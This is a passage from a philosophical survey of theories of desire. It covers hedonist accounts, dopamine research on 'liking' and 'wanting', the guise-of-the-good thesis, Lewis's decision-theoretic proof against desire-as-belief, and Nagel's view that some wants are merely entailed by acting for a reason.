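T. M. Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit all dispute the assumption that desires provide reasons in this way. One might think, for example, that Ruth's reason to order gin is that she will enjoy it, and that her desire gives her no further reason. Someone who thinks this can still agree with Smithies about the man with the radios, but will need a different argument.

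The remaining argument is that the theory gives the right answer in cases where theories based on action go wrong. Those theories wrongly imply that the man with the radios wants to do what he does and that the Weather Watchers want nothing. Smithies adds a man imagined by David Lewis, who feels pain just as other people do but whose pain has very different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the pain of holding his hand over a flame makes the man keep it there. A theory that identifies wanting with a disposition to act implies that he wants the pain to continue. Smithies thinks it much more plausible that he wants it to stop and that his body does the wrong thing.

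A functionalist whose account lists many effects can already agree about the radios and the Weather Watchers. They may be able to agree about this man too, by saying that he is in the state that typically makes people pull their hands away.

### Fantasies, cold showers and duty

Smithies accepts that a man who enjoys imagining that he has left his job and family to live alone in the woods does want this a little. He suggests that saying so would be misleading, because listeners would think the man's desire was strong enough to act on. Horror films are different, because people who enjoy picturing gruesome scenes may take pleasure in the picturing but not in the scenes. This distinction accounts for many of the fantasies Roughley had in mind, but not all of them. Someone may relish every detail of an imagined revenge and insist that he has no wish at all for it to happen. Smithies has to say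 that this person is wrong and has a weak wish for it.

Jock's showers present the opposite problem, a want without pleasure. Smithies discusses a similar example from Fred Feldman, in which Bob's car has broken down and he has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Bob doesn't enjoy the walk or the thought of it. Smithies replies that Bob may still take pleasure in it *as a means*. He would be annoyed if a parade blocked his route and pleased to find a way round it. Jock might be pleased, in the same grim way, to find the water cold. Pallies is not sure it makes sense to ask whether somebody takes pleasure in a thing instrumentally. One can take pleasure in having a carnival ticket, or only in the thought of the carnival, and it isn't obvious that there is anything in between.

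If Bob takes no pleasure of any kind in the walk, Smithies says, he doesn't want to walk. He walks because he wants beer and believes that walking is the only way to get it. This sounds odd if "want" is used weakly, for whatever moves a person to act, but Bob could naturally say that he doesn't want to walk but has to. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, similarly distinguishes wanting something merely in the sense of being disposed to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it. A hedonist can say that her theory is about attraction and still explain why Ruth goes to the dentist. Ruth is attracted to the prospect of keeping her teeth and knows that she has to go.

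This reply works only if something at the end of the chain is attractive. Feldman also describes a Kantian who wants to do his duty for its own sake and gets no pleasure from it. If the Kantian takes no pleasure even in the thought of doing his duty, and no displeasure in the thought of failing, Smithies denies that he desires to do it and says that he does it because he believes it is right. Smithies accepts that this means giving up the view, usually traced to Hume, that every action comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Many philosophers will be unwilling to give that view up. Smithies answers that people found it compelling largely because they had already defined desire by its effects on action.

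He says something similar about animals. An owl can want a vole if it can imagine catching one, perhaps as a visual image, and enjoys what it imagines. It doesn't need to think about its own imagining. A simpler creature that could feel pleasure but not represent anything beyond its present situation would have likes and dislikes but no desires.

### Wanting without any feeling

Roughley's Disaffected Weather Watchers, who feel nothing but still set standards for the weather, challenge every theory of this kind. Strawson warned functionalists not to assume that wanting and acting must go together everywhere just because they go together in human beings. Roughley thinks Strawson ignores his own warning when he comes to pleasure. If a creature that can't act can have wants, Roughley asks why one that can't feel could not have them too. He notes that Strawson reports a sense that creatures without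 feeling would desire nothing but doesn't argue for it.

Smithies's claim about reasons could give the hedonist an argument. If the original Weather Watchers came to believe that prayer brings sunshine, their pleasure in the thought of sunshine would give them a reason to pray. The Disaffected Weather Watchers probably would not have one. Sunshine would meet their standard, but it would please them no more than a playing radio pleases Quinn's man. The hedonist can say that they still have a standard for the weather but no longer want anything.

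A more ordinary case supports Roughley. Cleaners who knock at an office door and are asked what they want may answer, "To empty your rubbish bin." They aren't looking forward to emptying it, and they haven't been worrying about it. They have accepted a standard that came with the job. Smithies would presumably say that, like Bob, they do something they don't want to do in order to get something they do want, such as their wages. The Disaffected Weather Watchers have nothing that corresponds to wages, but the disagreement about them is partly about which of two attitudes should be called "wanting".

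Depression raises the same question about actual people. Smithies describes Barbara, who feels nothing while watching a match because she is depressed, but asks the barman not to change the channel. He says her depression *masks* her disposition to feel pleasure, as packing material may keep a fragile glass from breaking. He concedes, following Timothy Schroeder, that it is hard to say in more basic terms how masking a disposition differs from removing it. The difference matters to a hedonist because, if severe depression removed the disposition, hedonism would imply that Barbara was asking for something she did not want.

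### "Liking" and "wanting" in rats

Neuroscientists have tried to separate wanting from pleasure in the laboratory. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, controls only the pull that rewards have on an animal, which they call "wanting", and that other chemical systems control its pleasure in consuming them, which they call "liking". The quotation marks show that these are technical terms. Until the 1990s, the usual view was that dopamine controls the pleasure of eating, and that an animal is attracted to food because it anticipates this pleasure. That view seemed to explain why rats given a drug that blocks dopamine stop seeking food, since they would no longer enjoy it. *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) reviews the evidence.

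The experimenters measure "liking" by facial expression. Rats, monkeys and human infants make similar expressions in response to sweet tastes, and different ones in response to bitter tastes. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar, and shakes its head and wipes its mouth when it tastes something nasty. The experimenters measure "wanting" by what the animal does to get food, such as how eagerly it runs down a runway towards it, or by how much it eats.

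When experimenters destroy most of a rat's dopamine neurons or block dopamine with drugs, the rat stops approaching sweet food and may starve, but it still makes the normal "liking" expressions when they put the food in its mouth. Mice that have almost no dopamine because of a genetic defect also have to be fed artificially, but they still prefer sugar water to plain water. Anselme and Robinson report that mutant mice with dopamine levels elevated by 170 per cent seemed to "want" sugar more than normal mice in a runway, but showed no more "liking" when they tasted it. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat more while their faces showed more aversion to the taste.

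An experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge bears on the theory that wanting is expecting pleasure. They repeatedly showed rats a lever and then squirted a 9 per cent salt solution into their mouths. The rats hated it and learned to avoid the lever. Two days later, the experimenters injected them with two substances that mimic the brain's signals of salt deficiency. The next time the lever appeared, the rats were drawn to it, although they had never tasted the solution in this state and had always hated it before. If they wanted the salt, it was not because they had learned to expect pleasure from it. The experiment doesn't rule out that the injections made the thought of salt pleasant.

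Some evidence comes from people too. In a study by Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin, recovering addicts could choose between injections of cocaine, in doses from 4 to 50 milligrams, and injections of salt water. At 4 milligrams, they pressed the button for cocaine more often than the one for salt water. Yet they reported feeling no more from the cocaine, their hearts showed no response to it, and they thought they were sampling both equally.

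The facial expressions show how a rat responds to food that is already in its mouth, so they are evidence against a theory on which wanting something involves enjoying it when one gets it. But Schlick and Smithies tie wanting to pleasure in the thought of a thing, which the facial expressions don't measure, so it would be hasty to conclude that people and rats can want things without any relation to pleasure. Smithies suspects that rats with raised dopamine don't enjoy the prospect of food that disgusts them. If so, he says, they are like Quinn's man with the radios, and neuroscientists have separated motivation, not desire, from pleasure.

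There are other reasons to doubt that "wanting" is what philosophers mean by wanting. Anselme and Robinson describe it as a process below consciousness that makes particular stimuli attractive, and they contrast it with consciously wanting to see a film and arranging to be home when it starts. Ruth can want never to have been born, but it is hard to see what stimulus could be attracting her. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the unconscious processes and their conscious counterparts can each occur without the other, and that theirs is one interpretation of dopamine among several. If it is correct, it raises a difficulty for Schroeder's theory that desire is a matter of reward learning, because on their account dopamine does not control learning either.

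*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper, suggests instead that "wanting" is really having a goal or an intention. Its author describes playing one more game of solitaire when he is already bored, expects no pleasure from winning and would quite like to get back to work. An addict may similarly make elaborate plans to get a drug that he no longer expects to enjoy. If the only way to take the drug is one he has never used before, he will use that, so he isn't acting just from habit. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, a discussion of his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), likewise distinguishes affective desires from goal states and complains that many philosophers confuse them. If this is right, the evidence on both sides is compatible, since felt desires would involve pleasure and the states that dopamine produces would not be felt desires.

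### Defining pleasure by desire

All these theories take pleasure for granted and use it to explain desire. But Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, points out that the pressure of a massage, the taste of a cold beer and the smell of fresh bread don't seem to share any one feeling. He thinks they are all pleasures because the person having them wants to be having them. This also explains why pleasure is the opposite of pain, since a pain is a sensation that one wants not to be having.

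Heathwood refines the idea by saying that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it desires, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. The person must desire the sensation for its own sake because someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may want to feel it sting only as a sign that the alcohol is working. The desire must also be for that very sensation, and be held while it occurs. Someone may long for the taste of a cereal he loved as a child, buy a box and find it disgustingly sweet. He got the kind of taste he wanted, but he didn't want it once he had it.

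Feldman objects that a scientist who has made himself dizzy for research might come to want the dizziness for its own sake and still find it unpleasant. Heathwood doubts this, because if the scientist is drawn to the feeling and can give no further reason why, it is hard to see how he differs from someone who likes it. Kinakin (2026) raises a more general difficulty in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*. Heathwood's definition requires people to be directly aware of their own sensations. According to representationalism, a popular theory of consciousness, they can't be, because someone who tries to attend to the taste of honey finds only the sweetness of the honey. Kinakin concludes that one can't accept both representationalism and Heathwood's definition.

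Heathwood extends the approach to being pleased about something, which he takes to be wanting it to be so while believing that it is. Smithies offers Barbara as a counterexample, since she wants to be watching the match and believes that she is, but isn't pleased.

A philosopher cannot simply accept both reductions. Suppose that for Ruth to want tea is for her to be disposed to feel pleasure when she imagines having it, and that a feeling is a pleasure only if she wants to be having it. Then to explain what her wanting tea is, we have to mention her wanting a certain feeling. To explain that, we have to mention the pleasure she would take in imagining the feeling, and so on without end.

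Lewis's method can define several mental states at once, but only because the platitudes it uses also connect those states with things like kettles and reaching for them. A hedonist who used it to define pleasure and desire together would have become a functionalist, and the definition of desire would probably involve action again. Otherwise, we have to start with one of the two and define the other in terms of it. Smithies starts with pleasure, which he thinks nobody has managed to define in terms of anything else. Heathwood starts with desire and doesn't try to define it, saying only that to desire something is to favour it, or to give it a mental "thumbs up".

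## Wanting as seeing something as good

If to want something is to give it a mental thumbs up, as Heathwood says, one might expect people to approve of something about whatever they want. Many philosophers think that nobody wants anything without seeing some good in it. Medieval philosophers expressed this by saying that people desire things only under the appearance, or guise, of the good. "Good" is meant broadly here, so Ruth may see good in a cup of tea because it is hot, and in a lie because it gets her out of a dull party.

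In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum traces the thesis back to Plato. Kant called it an "old formula of the schools" and did not doubt it, at least where reason guides the will. Hobbes reversed it, holding that a man calls things good because he desires them. If he was right, seeing things as good cannot explain what desiring them is.

Tenenbaum states the thesis as a claim about intentional action, that whoever does something intentionally takes doing it to be good. Many defenders extend it to every desire, and only the extended thesis is about wanting as such. Döring and Eker, who reject the extended thesis, state the least it must claim in Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). Necessarily, if a person desires that *p* at some time, she evaluates *p* positively at that time. This rules out a want that began with a positive evaluation and continues after that evaluation has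 ended. It leaves open whether the want *is* the evaluation or only depends on one, and what sort of evaluation is involved.

### Judgements, appearances, reasons and norms

In Davidson's version, the evaluation is a judgement. He asked how a cook who wants to improve the taste of a stew could reason his way to adding sage. One premise is that adding sage will improve the taste. If the other is only "I improve the taste of the stew", nothing interesting follows. "I want to improve the taste" doesn't help either, because it describes the cook's desire without expressing it. Davidson proposed "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", from which the cook can conclude that adding sage is desirable. He later explained intentions as evaluative judgements too, of a stronger kind. Velleman (1992), a critic of the view, explains its appeal in *The Guise of the Good*. Philosophers sometimes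 say that desires push people into action, and sometimes that people act because they grasp something that justifies acting. If desires are value judgements, both can be true of the same action.

But people want things they judge to be worthless. Gary Watson described a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, though on reflection he sees nothing to be said for it. Tenenbaum would say that hitting the man *appears* good to him, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie also take desires to be appearances of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these appearances to the way something can look like Mikhail Gorbachev. That is a more complex appearance than looking white, but it still isn't a belief. On this view a person can consistently say "It would be good,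 but I don't want it", because she may believe that something is good when it doesn't seem good to her.

Tenenbaum also distinguishes two ways that wanting might involve goodness. Goodness might be part of the content of a person's attitude, so that Ruth thinks "Tea would be good." Or it might belong to the attitude itself. When Ruth believes that it is raining, she takes this to be true without needing to think about truth. Tenenbaum prefers the second version, on which Ruth similarly takes tea to be good by wanting it.

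T. M. Scanlon explains desire in terms of attention and reasons rather than goodness. He describes being beset by a desire for a new computer: he looks eagerly at the advertisements in Tuesday's paper and keeps thinking of the features of new models as reasons to have one, even though his considered judgement is that he has no reason to buy one. According to Scanlon, a person desires something if the thought of it keeps coming to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. This is a sufficient condition and suits wants that are active at the moment. To cover standing wants, the condition would have to be that she is *disposed* to have her attention drawn in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that wants also direct attention to things that are not reasons for what is wanted. A woman who wants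 her team to win notices people discussing the match, though their discussion is no reason for the team to win.

Alex Gregory sets out a bolder theory in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's volume. To desire to do something, he says, just *is* to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. So if Ruth believes she has some reason to buy a scarf because she has lost her old one, she has some desire to buy one. This would explain why wants respond to evidence. For example, when somebody offers Ruth a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether she wants it, she thinks about the sights, the food and the weather. The theory would also explain how a moral belief can move somebody to act, even if Hume was right that only desires can move people to act.

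Gregory's theory seems to conflict with the idea that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. He replies that one state can have both, towards different propositions. Ruth's state ought to fit the facts about whether she has a reason to buy a scarf, and it disposes her to make it true that she buys one. He compares the names "desire" and "belief about a reason" to different names for one multi-purpose penknife. Hunger also seems to be a problem, because people get hungry whatever they believe. Gregory separates the feeling in the abdomen, which isn't a belief, from the desire to eat. Somebody keeping a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire, and people often want pudding without the feeling.

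He thinks this theory does better than one based on appearances. A trailer makes *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but Gregory has heard from friends that it is terrible, and he doesn't much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looks dull in the trailer, but he has heard that it is wonderful, and he wants to go. His wants follow his beliefs about the films rather than how the films look. An appearance theorist could answer that a friend's praise also changes how good seeing a film seems. This is plausible, but it makes appearances of goodness less like the bent stick, which still looks bent whatever anyone says.

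Gregory's definition covers only desires to *do* something. He assumes without argument that one could treat other desires as desires to bring something about. The Weather Watchers are a test case for this assumption, because they want sunshine, yet creatures that cannot act could hardly believe that they have reasons to act. Federico Lauria's theory can account for their desire. Lauria holds that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. He means the "ought" in "There ought to be no cancer," which doesn't direct anyone to act. Like Tenenbaum, Lauria places this "ought" in the attitude rather than the content, so a creature can want sunshine without thinking "There ought to be sunshine."

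He argues for this partly from direction of fit. When the world doesn't match a norm or a desire, the world should change, whereas a belief that something is good should itself change if the thing turns out not to be good. The point also can't be that the person should *act* to satisfy her desire. Suppose Romeo wants to see Juliet and could arrange it by writing to her, but he runs into her by chance in Venice before he writes. He has not failed to do anything he should have done, because his desire only required that he see her.

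Lauria also argues from the oddity of wanting what one already has. A man standing in front of Niagara Falls would puzzle his companion if he said he wanted to see them. It sounds similarly odd to say that Sam ought to answer the question now and has just answered it. Petersson's woman in a warm bath, who wants to be in it, looks like a counterexample, though Lauria could say that she wants to stay in it. Lauria admits that a person who treats others with respect can still want to, but adds that she also still ought to, so the parallel between norms and desires holds.

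Lauria's last argument is that desires are distinct from evaluations. If he says he wanted a paper plane because he finds paper planes beautiful, his explanation is informative. It wouldn't be if wanting the plane were the same thing as evaluating it favourably, since a thing cannot cause itself. He concludes that desires are based on evaluations. This does less damage to the other theories than it seems to, because "It strikes me as good because it strikes me as beautiful" is also informative. Tenenbaum could say that the second clause specifies how the plane appears good.

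### Mud and radios

Two arguments persuade most of those who accept the thesis. One comes from G. E. M. Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional if a special sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Tenenbaum illustrates how the questioning goes. Somebody is pumping water, and we ask him why. If he answers "so that the water can go a further mile south", we will want to know why he wants that. If he answers that it will reach children who have no clean water, we have no need to ask again. Anscombe called an answer of this kind a desirability characterisation. Suppose instead that a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and that when we ask what for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything and that there is nothing nice or useful about it. He merely wants it. Anscombe thought we would not understand him. The argument runs:

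1. If a want explains why a person did something intentionally, it shows what there was to be said for doing it from her point of view.
2. A want shows this only if she sees something good in what she wants.
3. So a person sees something good in what she wants whenever her want explains an intentional action.

The conclusion doesn't yet apply to Ruth's want for a fine Saturday, which explains no action of that kind. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, suggests a way to extend it, which is to ascribe a desire to somebody only if doing so reveals the good she *would* have in view if she acted on it.

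Platts also doubts whether the saucer of mud is a good example, because it isn't clear what the man wants. He might want to own the mud, or to have it at his disposal. In a clearer example from Anscombe, a man hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he is doing it for no particular reason. We know what he is doing, but we still find him baffling.

But people can be baffled by their own wants. Platts imagines someone who studies a foreign community by joining in its rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. One day he finds himself drawn to one of these rituals for its own sake, before he can say what is desirable about it. Platts thinks many of us are in this position with many of our desires. A lonely husband kisses his wife's photograph before he goes to sleep, and it is hard to say what good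 he sees in it. Platts holds that such people perceive something as desirable and haven't yet found words for it. That may be right, but anyone who says this can no longer conclude that a person doesn't want something just because he can't say anything in its favour.

The other argument comes from Warren Quinn's man who turns on radios, and it concerns what wants give people reason to do:

1. If a person wants something, her wanting it makes it reasonable, at least to some extent, for her to pursue it.
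2. The man's disposition to turn on radios doesn't make it reasonable to any extent for him to turn them on.
3. So wanting something isn't merely being disposed to bring it about.
4. Only an evaluation of the radios' being on as good could supply what his disposition lacks.
5. So wanting something involves evaluating it as good.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Smithies can accept the first three premises and replace the evaluation with pleasure. Döring and Eker doubt that an evaluation would help at all.

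Suppose Quinn's man tells us that it is good for radios to be on, but cannot say in what way it is good. He seems just as baffling as before. As *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* explains, Kieran Setiya makes this objection to the argument from intelligibility, arguing that merely seeing an action as good does not make it intelligible. A defender can answer that the man must see the radios' being on as good in some *particular* way, for instance as cheerful or companionable. We would then understand him, but perhaps because we know what it is like to be drawn to cheerful things, and not because he has classified cheerfulness as good.

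A review of Tenenbaum's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a related point. An explanation of why something appears good to a person will not always mention a further appearance of goodness. Tenenbaum himself says that one can sometimes make sense of a desire by showing how it fits with the person's other desires. The reviewer asks why, if that is enough to make an appearance of goodness intelligible, it couldn't make an action intelligible directly.

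Setiya also attacks the first premise of Anscombe's argument. He thinks a person who acts for a reason must have some idea of why she is acting, but need not think it is a good reason. A man who orders a fourth drink "because the bar is still open" may add that this is no reason to have one. Tenenbaum would probably say that the drink still has some appeal for him. Setiya can agree, but deny that being drawn to a drink is the same as its seeming good to him.

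### Wanting the bad

Michael Stocker complained in 1979 that philosophers overwhelmingly believed that "the good and only the good attracts". He thought both halves were false. Depressed people can see that something would be good without being attracted to it at all. And a person in a fit of guilt may want to make his own life worse.

The depressed person is a problem only for those who say that believing something is good, or believing that one has a reason to do it, is enough for wanting it. Gregory says this, and he replies by distinguishing wanting from being motivated. In his view, desires have the power to motivate in the way that beer has the power to make people drunk, though it doesn't always do so. A smoker who knows she should give up but goes on smoking would say that she would prefer to stop. Her situation is frustrating because she wants to stop but her want isn't motivating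 her. This seems right about many smokers, but a person in a deep depression may say that she no longer wants anything, and Gregory has to say that she is mistaken.

Tenenbaum has a subtler account of people who act against their better judgement. He borrows Descartes's distinction between grasping the reasons for a conclusion and merely knowing that there are some. A student who once followed a geometrical proof may later remember only that the theorem was proved, and can then doubt it. Similarly, Ruth, lying awake on Wednesday, may know that she has excellent reasons to go to the dentist without having them clearly in mind, while she vividly imagines the needle.

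The guilty man needs a different treatment, since he wants his life to go worse *because* that would be bad for him. Velleman's Satan, the extreme case, wants to do things precisely because they are bad. Velleman complains that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he sees value in it. He also complains that the theory leaves no room for people who are disaffected, silly, satanic or punk. According to Fremstedal (2023), Velleman and others regard despair as almost a paradigm of this diabolic evil. Fremstedal adds that such evil might be possible in principle even if it never occurs.

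Gregory distinguishes the guise of the good from the "guise of reasons", the thesis that people desire to act only in ways they believe they have normative reason to act. He thinks the guise of reasons can allow for Satan, who believes he has reasons to do bad things, and for the guilty man, who believes there are reasons to make his own life worse. This reply works for the guilty man, who probably thinks he deserves to suffer, but it works less well for Satan. If Satan thinks the badness of a deed counts in favour of doing it, he is merely mistaken about reasons, and Velleman meant him to be something worse than that.

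Raz's *The Guise of the Bad* defends the original thesis by separating two claims about Satan. The first is that someone can do what he believes to be bad for the reason that it is bad. The second is that the features that make an action bad can motivate him to do it, even though he has no false beliefs about it. The second claim is easier to reconcile with the guise of the good. A girl who steals a lipstick may be drawn by the fact that stealing is forbidden, because she finds defiance exciting and sees excitement as good. Satan would refute the thesis only if he did not enjoy his defiance, admire it, or see any point in it. It is hard to be sure that such a Satan would still want anything. But Anscombe's argument implies that difficulty, so the difficulty will not impress those who doubt her argument.

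Velleman has a further argument, which doesn't depend on Satan. He grants that to want something is to regard it as *to be brought about*, in roughly the way that to believe something is to regard it as true. The attitude version calls this regarding it as good, but Velleman denies that it amounts to a value judgement, or that it could justify acting in the way a value judgement could. When Ruth supposes for the sake of argument that her tooth is sound, she treats this as true in a sense without judging that it is. She might likewise treat something as to be brought about without judging that it deserves to be. Tenenbaum can reply that desires, unlike suppositions, are meant to be correct, because a desire for something bad is defective in the way that a false belief is. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* observes that this is too weak to establish the thesis, since Satan's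 desires could be defective by the standards of practical reason without anything appearing good to him.

### Children and rats

A young child wants things long before it has any concept of what is worth wanting. Velleman adds that adults could hardly teach the child that concept except by disciplining the wants it already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about rats. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it doesn't seem to represent anything as good. If rats can want things without representing them as good, perhaps people can too.

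Davidson could reply that a value judgement is only the natural *expression* of a desire, and that the child has the desire but will learn to express it later. Velleman answers that Davidson would then lose what made the theory attractive. If a desire can move the child before it grasps that anything is desirable, the child can act on the desire without grasping any justification for what it does. The two stories of action, one about what moves the agent and the other about what justifies the action, would then be separate again.

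Gregory offers two ways to describe what moves animals to act. The generous one is to say that a cat believes it has a reason to drink milk, though it has only a minimal grasp of what a reason is. Its grasp of what milk is is also minimal, since it doesn't know that milk comes from mammals, and nobody concludes that it can't want milk. The stingy one is to say that animals have drives, which are more primitive than desires. He would allow a mixture, attributing beliefs about reasons to chimpanzees and drives to salmon. He admits that people say salmon want things, but replies that they also say a car doesn't want to start. This comparison needs more argument, because a hungry infant differs from a car in many of the ways that matter to functionalists and hedonists, and its wants are the ones that the parents Velleman describes have to discipline.

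The attitude version may handle animals better. If goodness doesn't have to be part of what a creature thinks, a rat might take safety to be good just by wanting it. Tenenbaum says that infants and animals conceive of things as good even though none of their representations has the content that something is good. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* piece calls this puzzling, and it is hard to say what taking safety to be good adds to the rat's wanting to be safe. If it adds nothing, the thesis is true of rats, but functionalists and hedonists could accept it too. Animals might instead represent goodness without concepts, as they may represent distances. That would add something to wanting, but someone would have to show that rats do it.

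### Lewis's proof

In 1988, David Lewis used decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to argue against the idea that desires are beliefs about goodness. He targeted the claim that a rational person wants something exactly to the extent that she believes it to be good. He returned to the argument in 1996.

Let *A* be the proposition that the dentist will pull Ruth's tooth, and *G* the proposition that it would be good if he did. Her credence in a proposition, written *C*, is how strongly she believes it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of the argument, something is either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0. *V(A)* is how much Ruth wants *A*. The claim is then:

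V(A) = C(G)

In decision theory, *V(A)* is the average value of the ways in which *A* might come true, weighted by how likely each is. If Ruth becomes certain that the dentist will pull the tooth, she stops giving any credence to the ways in which he doesn't. The ways in which he does keep their relative weights, so *V(A)* stays the same. If the claim holds both before and after she becomes certain, her credence in *G* can't have changed either. So *C(G)* must equal *C(G | A)*, her credence in *G* on the supposition that *A* is true, which means that *A* and *G* must be independent. Since the claim covers a rational person whatever she learns, they must also stay independent whatever she learns.

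They do not. Suppose Ruth begins with a credence of 1/2 in each, and they are independent. A nurse who knows the truth about both tells her only that at least one is true.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| He pulls it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He pulls it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He leaves it, and pulling it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He leaves it, and pulling it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

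Ruth's credences in *A* and *G* have both risen to 2/3. But pulling the tooth is good in only one of the two equally likely possibilities in which he pulls it, so *C(G | A)* is still 1/2, and *A* and *G* are no longer independent. The value of *A* hasn't changed either, because the nurse's news excluded none of the ways the tooth might come out. Ruth is now more confident that it would be good to have the tooth out, but if she is rational, she wants it out exactly as much as before.

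The proof does not apply to Stampe's and Oddie's views, because they take desires to be appearances of goodness, which aren't beliefs. Gregory's view is more vulnerable, because he treats weaker desires as beliefs in weaker reasons, and one could try to construct a similar argument about reasons. He explicitly leaves Lewis's objection for another occasion.

Huw Price, in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989), suggested that the claim used the wrong credence. When Ruth considers how much she wants the tooth out, she should ask how likely it is to be good *supposing that it happens*. The claim becomes V(A) = C(G | A). In the example both sides are 1/2 before and after the nurse speaks. This escapes the proof, but it implies that any two rational people must want a possibility equally if it is complete enough to settle every question, including what is good. Supposing that such a possibility is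 actual, every rational person's credence that it is good must be the same, either 1 or 0. Rational people can then differ in their other wants only because they disagree about what is likely. Somebody who thinks that goodness is the same for everyone may welcome this, but it does not allow Ruth to prefer tea and her neighbour coffee unless the difference in their tastes is itself part of what makes each drink good.

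Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit, in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), kept the original claim but questioned whether *G* is the same proposition throughout. "It is raining here" expresses different propositions in different places. Similarly, if what is good depends partly on the judge's state of mind, "It would be good to have the tooth out" may express one proposition before Ruth hears the news and another afterwards. Her credence in the old proposition rises to 2/3, but her credence in the new one can be 1/2, which matches the value of *A*. Hájek and Pettit argue that several theories of value already imply that goodness depends on the judge in a similar way. Many defenders of the guise of the good would find this uncomfortable, because they wanted goodness to guide desire as truth guides belief. It is less clear how goodness can do that if what counts as good changes every time a person learns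 something.

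## Wanting as something entailed by acting for a reason

If Ruth wants things because of the good she sees in them, what she sees might be enough to explain what she does, and her want might add nothing to the explanation. Thomas Nagel argued for something like this in a short passage of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), and several moral philosophers have since built on it. Roughley calls the resulting position the pure entailment view. On this view, we ascribe some wants to a person only because they follow from her acting for a reason, and these wants explain nothing further.

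### Motivated and unmotivated desires

Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires from motivated ones. As Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, an unmotivated desire "just assails us". Hunger, for example, is caused by lack of food, but nobody reasons her way to being hungry. A person has a motivated desire because of something else she thinks, decides or wants. If Ruth is hungry and believes there is no food in the house, she will want to go shopping. This motivated desire depends on an unmotivated one, her hunger, and Nagel asked whether all motivated desires depend on unmotivated ones.

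Suppose Ruth pays a hundred pounds a month into a pension because she sees that she will need the money when she is seventy. A follower of Hume will say that seeing this could not have moved her by itself. In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends the Humean theory as the claims that nobody acts without a desire and that reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from a desire she already has. On this view, Ruth's desire to save must come from another desire, presumably to be comfortable in old age.

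Nagel agreed that Ruth wants to be comfortable in old age, but he didn't think this helped the Humean. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Ruth saves because she believes that saving will provide for her old age.
2. If someone does something because she believes it will bring about an end, it follows that she wants that end.
3. So Ruth wants to be provided for in her old age.
4. This follows simply from the fact that her belief moves her to save, so it doesn't show that the want helped the belief to move her.
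5. So the want need not be one of the causes of her saving.

Her want is "only a logically necessary condition" of her saving, as Nagel put it. His second step requires only the weak sense of "want", so it is consistent with people often saying that they don't want to do what they are doing.

Nagel treated Ruth's want to *save* in much the same way. Whatever explains why she wants to save also explains why she saves, so an explanation of her saving can leave the want out. In Alvarez's example, a woman's reason for selling her car is that this will save her money. That is also her reason for wanting to sell it, and her wanting to sell it is not a further reason for selling.

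Pigden explains in *A Niggle at Nagel* that Nagel wanted to show that reason requires altruism, so he needed beliefs to be able to move people without an independent desire. If a fact can move Ruth only with the help of a want she happens to have, then a stranger's pain gives her a reason to help only if she happens to care about it, and callous people are making no mistake.

Prudence was a good place to start, because few people think that being poor at seventy matters only to those who care about it at thirty. Nagel also thought the Humean account of prudence implied that people have too many reasons to act. If a present desire about the future gives Ruth a reason to save, then a passing desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow should give her a reason to arrange for one, which Nagel thought clearly irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that a Humean can account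 for both prudence and desires like this one.

### McDowell, Platts and Dancy

Philippa Foot accepted Nagel's argument. She said that a man who shops today so as not to be hungry tomorrow does want to avoid hunger, but that "want" here indicates "a motivational direction and nothing more". At the time she also believed that moral requirements give reasons only to people with suitable desires. In 1978 John McDowell turned Nagel's argument against her. If seeing that an action is in her interest can move Ruth by itself, seeing that an action is kind could do so too. We would say that she wanted to be kind, but saying this would be "simply consequential" on taking her to act for that reason. McDowell was concerned less with causes than with what belongs in a full statement of someone's reason, and he denied that the desire is an extra component which people leave out only because it is obvious.

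Platts cites the same passage of Nagel's but doesn't conclude that desires do nothing. He draws on Stephen Schiffer's distinction between reason-following and reason-providing desires. When Ruth acts on a reason-following desire, her reason for wanting to do something is also her reason for doing it, and she thinks it would be a reason even if she didn't have the desire. A reason-providing desire itself supplies her reason, because she acts for the pleasure or relief of satisfying it.

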